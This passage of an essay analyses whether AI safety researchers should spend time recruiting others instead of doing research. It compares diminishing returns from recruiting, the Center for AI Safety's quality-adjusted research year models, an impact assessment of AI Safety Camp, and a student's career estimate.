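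Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the recruiter from the same correct figures, and neither conclusion follows. One might urge her to recruit full time because her first three months yielded 8.75 months of work, nearly three times the research time she gave up. The other might urge her not to recruit at all because a full year of recruiting would be worse than a year of research. Even nine months of recruiting would leave the field better off than none, although the last six would be almost entirely wasted.

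How long someone should recruit depends on the person. If the recruiter were three times as productive a researcher, the same recruits would be worth 1.7 months of her own work in the first month and 0.8 in the second, so she should stop after one. As in the skewed-output example, better researchers should recruit less. If instead her productivity were unchanged but her returns from recruiting fell by only 10% a month, the twelfth month would still yield about 1.6 months of her own work, and she should recruit all year. Differences of this size between people don't seem unusual, so Carey's range of a month to a year is plausible.

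The table does not show that she should recruit for three months every year. If she has met nobody new by next January, she starts at the fourth month's yield, so she should spend the whole year on research. Greenblatt's suggestion partly avoids this problem, because a researcher who recruits for a few hours a week keeps meeting new students and colleagues and can always talk to the most promising first.

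### When an organisation escapes

An organisation can avoid the decline if new people keep arriving. Suppose the recruiter runs a programme whose supply of candidates is completely renewed every three months. Each quarter then yields 8.75 months of work, or 35 a year, against 12 for research, so full-time recruiting is clearly the right choice for her. If the supply is renewed only every six months, as it might be at a university with two intakes a year, full-time recruiting yields 19.7 months a year. That still beats full-time research, but she would do better to recruit for the first three months of each half-year and do research for the rest, which yields 23.5.

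MATS doesn't seem to be short of applicants or prospective mentors. Kidd reports that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. It accepted every prospective mentor in 2022 and 27% for its winter 2026 programme. These figures don't show that the applicants are as good as before. Habryka pointed out that acceptance rates would also fall if the programme were attracting more of the wrong people, and Kidd agreed that the figures didn't settle the matter by themselves.

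Unlike individuals, organisations can also reuse their work. A course can use the same curriculum with each new cohort, and 80,000 Hours notes that organisers can survey each group and improve the programme for the next. An organisation's first months may therefore be its least productive, whereas Carey's best months came early.

Returns can still fall as an organisation adds recruiters, even with a steady supply of candidates. In the example with quarterly renewal, suppose a second recruiter joins and works with the same candidates. Together they yield 9.84 months of work each quarter instead of 8.75, so the newcomer adds about 4.4 months over the year but gives up 12 months of research. The average of 19.7 months per recruiter is therefore a misleading guide to whether to hire a third. The newcomer should join only if she can reach different people or remove whatever limits the programme,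 such as a shortage of mentors.

Returns may eventually fall for a whole field as well. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021) models a movement that divides its resources between direct work and recruiting while members steadily leave or die. If the movement is patient enough and recruiting has diminishing returns, its size approaches a constant, and recruiters then only replace the members who are lost. A field growing by 20–30% a year is presumably still some way from that point, but it may get there within a recruiter's career.

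## Published estimates of recruiting against direct research

Very few people have published estimates that measure recruiting and research in the same unit. The most thorough attempt is a set of models from July 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and runs recruiting programmes. CAIS commissioned the models to help it choose between programmes, including several of its own. The models are now dated, since the field had perhaps half as many people in 2023 as in 2025, and CAIS had already discontinued one of the courses it modelled. But nobody seems to have published anything as detailed since.

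### The quality-adjusted research year

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research, done today, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at the peak of their productivity. The research must be as relevant to safety as work on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. CAIS converts all other research into QARYs with weights:

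- **Type of researcher.** A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one.
- **Ability.** Someone twice as able as the average machine-learning researcher counts double.
- **Relevance.** Research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) counts 10 times as much as adversarial robustness. Research with little bearing on safety counts as zero.
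- **Time.** Research counts for less if the researcher is early in their career or may have left AI by then, and it loses 20% of its value for each year of delay.

For each of 60 years, CAIS multiplies together a participant's hours worked, relevance, productivity, time discount and chance of still being in AI. It adds up the yearly results and multiplies the sum by the first two weights to get the participant's total. The benefit of a programme is the total for all its participants minus what they would have produced without it.

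*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the method with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work for 58 years. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). All ten add 11.6, which is equivalent to 58 QARYs per $1 million.

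The same article then applies more realistic numbers to real programmes. One is a well-funded student group at a top university, a composite of groups like the one Kaufman joined at Harvard. It costs $350,000, of which $68,000 is fixed and the rest grows with the number of students. If its members were like the ten undergraduates, it would produce 180 QARYs, which implies about 155 students. The article then replaces the 2% with separate guesses about how many students will pursue safety seriously, get into a leading PhD programme and find a research post, with and without the group. This lowers the total to 170. Allowing for ability and for the topics students would work on raises it to 980. Finally, the adjustments for productivity, leaving AI and lateness cut it to 50.

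That last step matters more than all the others. It divides the student group's total by about 20, and the total for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students, by about 70. The student group's total falls less because some of its members are already doing PhDs and will produce research soon.

### What the models found

CAIS compared its programmes with two simple alternatives, funding a talented scientist to research trojans for one year or funding a talented PhD student to do so for five.

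| | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | | | |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| **Professionals** | | | |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
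| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| **Direct research** | | | |
| Scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Among the student programmes, only the stipends do better than funding the scientist. The student group comes close, and Atlas does much worse, mainly because it spent so much on each participant (about $80,000, judging by the first step of its calculation). All three programmes for professionals do better than either form of direct funding.

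The strangest result is for the social event, which cost about $15 per person. CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. One reader went through the code and found that the model credited the event with about half a QARY per attendee, on the assumption that it made their later research about 25% more relevant. The reader found this surprising, and suspected a mistake because the code divided the total gain by 400 attendees while the model assumed an average of about 312.

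CAIS expected a social event to be much harder to expand than a workshop or a prize, and it did not conclude that it should spend its whole budget on social events. It presented all the results as a starting point for discussion.

QARYs also count only research. Work by lobbyists and civil servants counts as zero, as does work by operations managers, whom Topaz and colleagues think the field lacks most. A programme that trained fifty excellent policy advisers would therefore score zero, whatever it cost.

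### How much of this was measured

CAIS knew roughly what its own programmes had cost and how many people had come. The other inputs to its estimates were judgements by its staff and by people who run such programmes, and the article on student programmes describes most of them as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". The organisers of Atlas were too busy to comment on the ones for their programme. CAIS tried to compensate by being optimistic about outside programmes when it was very unsure, but Atlas still came last.

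Relevance was the most important of these judgements. CAIS estimated it by asking practitioners what participants worked on and how a programme might have changed that. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, it assumed that 2% of the contenders' later research would shift towards trojans, raising the average relevance of that research from 5.05 to 5.15. Nobody could detect such a small change by looking at a few contenders, but nearly all of the challenge's long-term benefit depends on it. CAIS recognised this weakness and recommended that future assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. It also calculated that two plausible views of relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

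One reader asked which of the critical inputs came from evidence and which from CAIS's own views. The reader also asked how CAIS arrived at its ability figures (about 1.1 for Atlas participants and 0.9 for those on the summer course) and whether it still relied on the models. Nobody replied in the thread.

### Can one scientist be worth 84 research years?

Another reader couldn't see how funding one scientist could produce more than 80 years of research when funding a PhD student produced only about 8. The reader suggested that the models might have counted indirect effects, such as the funded person becoming interested in safety and then doing more safety work or mentoring others.

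Oliver Z, who posts on CAIS's behalf, confirmed that nearly all of the figure of 84 comes from two assumptions: the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant. Multiplying these gives 100. The discount for lateness removes a little over a tenth even within the first year, and the scientist is very slightly below peak productivity, which brings the figure down to 84.

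CAIS applies the same two factors of ten to the PhD student, but it counts an hour of a student's research as a tenth of a scientist's, assumes a student halfway through the degree has about half of peak productivity, and discounts the later years. Multiplying these by the five years gives roughly 12, and the exact model gives 8.7. Oliver Z defended the tenfold gap between scientists and new PhDs on the grounds that few PhDs become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations.

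A third reader looked for the scientist's tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. Nobody answered this question either. The published result of 84 must have used the tenfold figure somewhere, so the reader may have missed it, but outsiders should be able to find an assumption that decides the comparison. With an ability of one, funding the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs, or about 17 per $1 million. The student group would then be eight times as good as direct research instead of slightly worse.

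So the comparison between the student group and the scientist mostly reflects what CAIS assumed about whom a donor can fund. A donor who can reliably pick scientists ten times better than average should fund them, while one who would get an average scientist should fund the student group. CAIS also gave the direct research full credit, because it assumed that the scientist would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant. If there was an even chance that someone else would have paid for the same work, the 170 falls to 85 and the student group is again the better choice.

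### How the ranking depends on the discount

CAIS justified its 20% discount by pointing to how research topics grow. A new topic often grows exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence its direction far more than a late one. CAIS thought that if work on interpreting the inner workings of neural networks had started a year sooner, the topic might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. It considered even 30% plausible, but acknowledged that others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and so has to come later.

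A third-year university student might finish a PhD eight years from now. At CAIS's rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research then. But someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would value a year of research today at less than three months of research then.

The ranking therefore depends on the discount rate. A higher rate favours professionals over students and, among the student programmes, the group with PhD students over Atlas. The student group is the best of the four at very high rates but ties for last at very low ones. At low enough rates, the undergraduate stipends rank above everything else in the models, including the social event.

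The base case in the running example uses a lower discount rate of 8%. At CAIS's rate, M falls from 0.9 to about 0.4, or from 2.9 to about 1.2 with the more favorable inputs. A recruiter who accepts CAIS's view of timing needs recruits who are better than those in the base case, or who would be less likely to enter the field without her.

### AI Safety Camp

The other published estimate starts from what happened to actual participants. AI Safety Camp puts people interested in safety into small teams that each work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess it. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) discloses that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Holton investigated independently. One director appears in the report as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces.

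Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had taken part in three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting work from the camp itself. They then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

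Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants in all the camps, and 24 people, about a tenth of the total, replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camps changed nobody's direction among those who didn't reply, they changed the direction of 1.6% of all participants. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

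This is better evidence than most programmes have, because it doesn't rely on participants choosing to answer. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 8 would have turned to safety anyway. With only 8 cases out of 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% because of chance alone. Counting anyone with one publication as a researcher is also a lenient standard.

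The organisers were proposing to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so the camp would cost between $6,000 and $60,000 for each new researcher. That calculation applies the old success rate to a much larger camp, since the first of the three online camps had only 32 participants. It also leaves out what other programmes and funders spend on the same people. One alumnus wrote in the discussion that after the camp he did two rounds of MATS and then received a research grant.

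After a reader pointed him to CAIS's models, Holton made a quick comparison. If a new researcher does 10 QARYs of work and costs $30,000, $1 million buys 333 QARYs. He thought this was close to CAIS's figure for its summer course, which was actually 19. It is close to CAIS's figure for undergraduate stipends, which was 340.

Joel Becker objected that 333 was much too high. CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years of work today. Holton accepted this and reduced each career to 4.5 years. He also assumed that half of the alumni become scientists and ignored the rest, which brought the result down to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before they start would halve that figure.

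That leaves about 38 QARYs per $1 million, less than a quarter of what CAIS expected from funding a scientist directly. But the scientist's figure includes the two factors of ten, and the camp's figure includes neither. If the camp's alumni also work on topics as relevant as trojans, its figure rises to about 380, and recruiting produces more than twice as many QARYs per dollar as funding the scientist.

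### Who pays the recruits

Holton and Yagudin also asked whether a funder should spend its next dollar on creating a new researcher or supporting an existing one. They estimated that supporting an existing researcher costs about $80,000 a year, and tentatively concluded that creating a new one was slightly better. But they thought this depended on who pays the new researcher afterwards, because the funder gets the later research for free if a university or a company pays.

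If the same funder pays for both recruitment and salary, the advantage disappears. A researcher who costs $30,000 to recruit and $80,000 a year for ten years costs $83,000 per year of work, compared with $80,000 for someone who is already available. Recruiting then makes sense only if the new person is better or if nobody suitable is waiting for a grant. Kidd objected in the discussion that, because mentors are scarcer than money, a donor can't simply choose between funding a new researcher and funding another year of an existing researcher's work.

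CAIS's table has the same gap. The cost of direct research includes the researcher's pay, but the cost of a recruiting programme excludes its recruits' later pay. In the example of the ten undergraduates, 11.6 years of work at $500,000 a year would add $5.8 million to the programme's cost. The programme would then produce 1.9 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58, compared with 2 per $1 million from paying an average scientist to do the same research.

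This correction applies in full to someone who will live on grants from the field's own donors, but not to the undergraduates in the example. They would have become researchers anyway, so an employer who lets them choose safety topics is already paying them.

### One student's career

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing a career tried to calculate the value of one more safety researcher. The student would graduate in 2029 and assumed that useful work would end when AGI arrived, around 2033, leaving 3.6 years to contribute.

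New researchers produce less than established ones, so the student counted the first two years at 0.3. This figure comes from a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 of the average per person. The student counted the remaining 1.6 years at 0.7, which gives a total of 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years.

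The student's unit is a year of an average researcher's output, not a QARY, so the 1.7 can't go into CAIS's table. The 1.7 also doesn't account for the possibility that somebody else would have taken the job. To adjust for this, the student assumed that 30% of the work would be additional, which reduces the estimate to about half a year. The student cited the growth in applications to MATS to support the 30% but called the number a judgement.

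The student compared research with donating to global health charities and concluded that research was far better. The calculation doesn't mention recruiting, but it implies that a researcher of average productivity who spends a year persuading one such student gives up a full year of research and gains the field half a year of research. She would need to persuade two students a year to break even, and more if later research counts for less. Recruiting older people would help, since someone who could start in 2027 would have about two more years to do research.

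### From a donor's dollar to a researcher's year

CAIS built its models for an organisation with a budget. A donor wants to know which programme produces the most research per dollar, and a programme can do well on that measure simply by being cheap. A researcher considering a job at one needs to know how much research it produces per year of staff time, and how much she would otherwise have done herself.

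The models obscure the second quantity because they value organisers' time at their wages. If an outstanding researcher and a mediocre one would earn the same salary for running a student group, the group costs the same either way, but the field loses far more research when the outstanding one runs it.

Converting one answer into the other means subtracting what the programme's other spending would have achieved elsewhere from its total benefit, then dividing the result by the years of staff time and by the QARYs the recruiter would produce in a year of research. Her salary cancels out if she would earn about the same in both jobs.

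Suppose CAIS's student group needs two full-time organisers paid $100,000 each (both numbers are invented). Its 50 QARYs come to 25 per organiser. The remaining $150,000 of its budget would have produced about 25 QARYs if a donor had given it to CAIS's talented scientist instead. Subtracting those leaves about 12 per organiser.

| What the organiser would otherwise do | QARYs per year | M, ignoring other spending | M, after other spending |
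|---|---|---|---|
| Average scientist, adversarial robustness | 0.84 | 30 | 15 |
| Talented PhD student, trojans | 1.7 | 14 | 7 |
| Average scientist, trojans | 8.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Talented scientist, trojans | 84 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The group produces 140 QARYs per $1 million in every row, so the rows are equivalent for a donor. But running the group is clearly the right choice for the average scientist working on adversarial robustness and clearly the wrong one for the talented scientist. The table gives each organiser an equal share of the group's whole benefit, so a third organiser who joined the same group would have a lower M.

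AI Safety Camp's results are easier to convert into M, because the 5–10% figure already accounts for people who would have entered the field anyway. At the midpoint of that range, 100 participants a year produce about 7.5 additional researchers. If two organisers work on the camp full time and the recruits otherwise match the base case, M is about 11.

That leaves out the people who lead the research projects, whose time the field gives up even if nobody pays for it. If they spend the equivalent of two years in total, M falls to 5.6. If the recruits stay for three years instead of ten, which is quite possible when the evidence is a single publication, it falls to 2.2. And if half of them would have entered the field without the camp, M is 1.1, so a programme that looked eleven times as good as research is barely above break-even.

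Pay can also make the two answers differ. In the base case, the recruiter's year produces 0.9 of a year of research. If she would earn $100,000 as a researcher and $80,000 as a recruiter, a donor gets about an eighth more research per dollar by paying her to recruit, even though the field ends up with a tenth of a year less research. The $20,000 saved makes up for that loss only if somebody spends it on safety, and renting a house for one student retreat could use up most of it.
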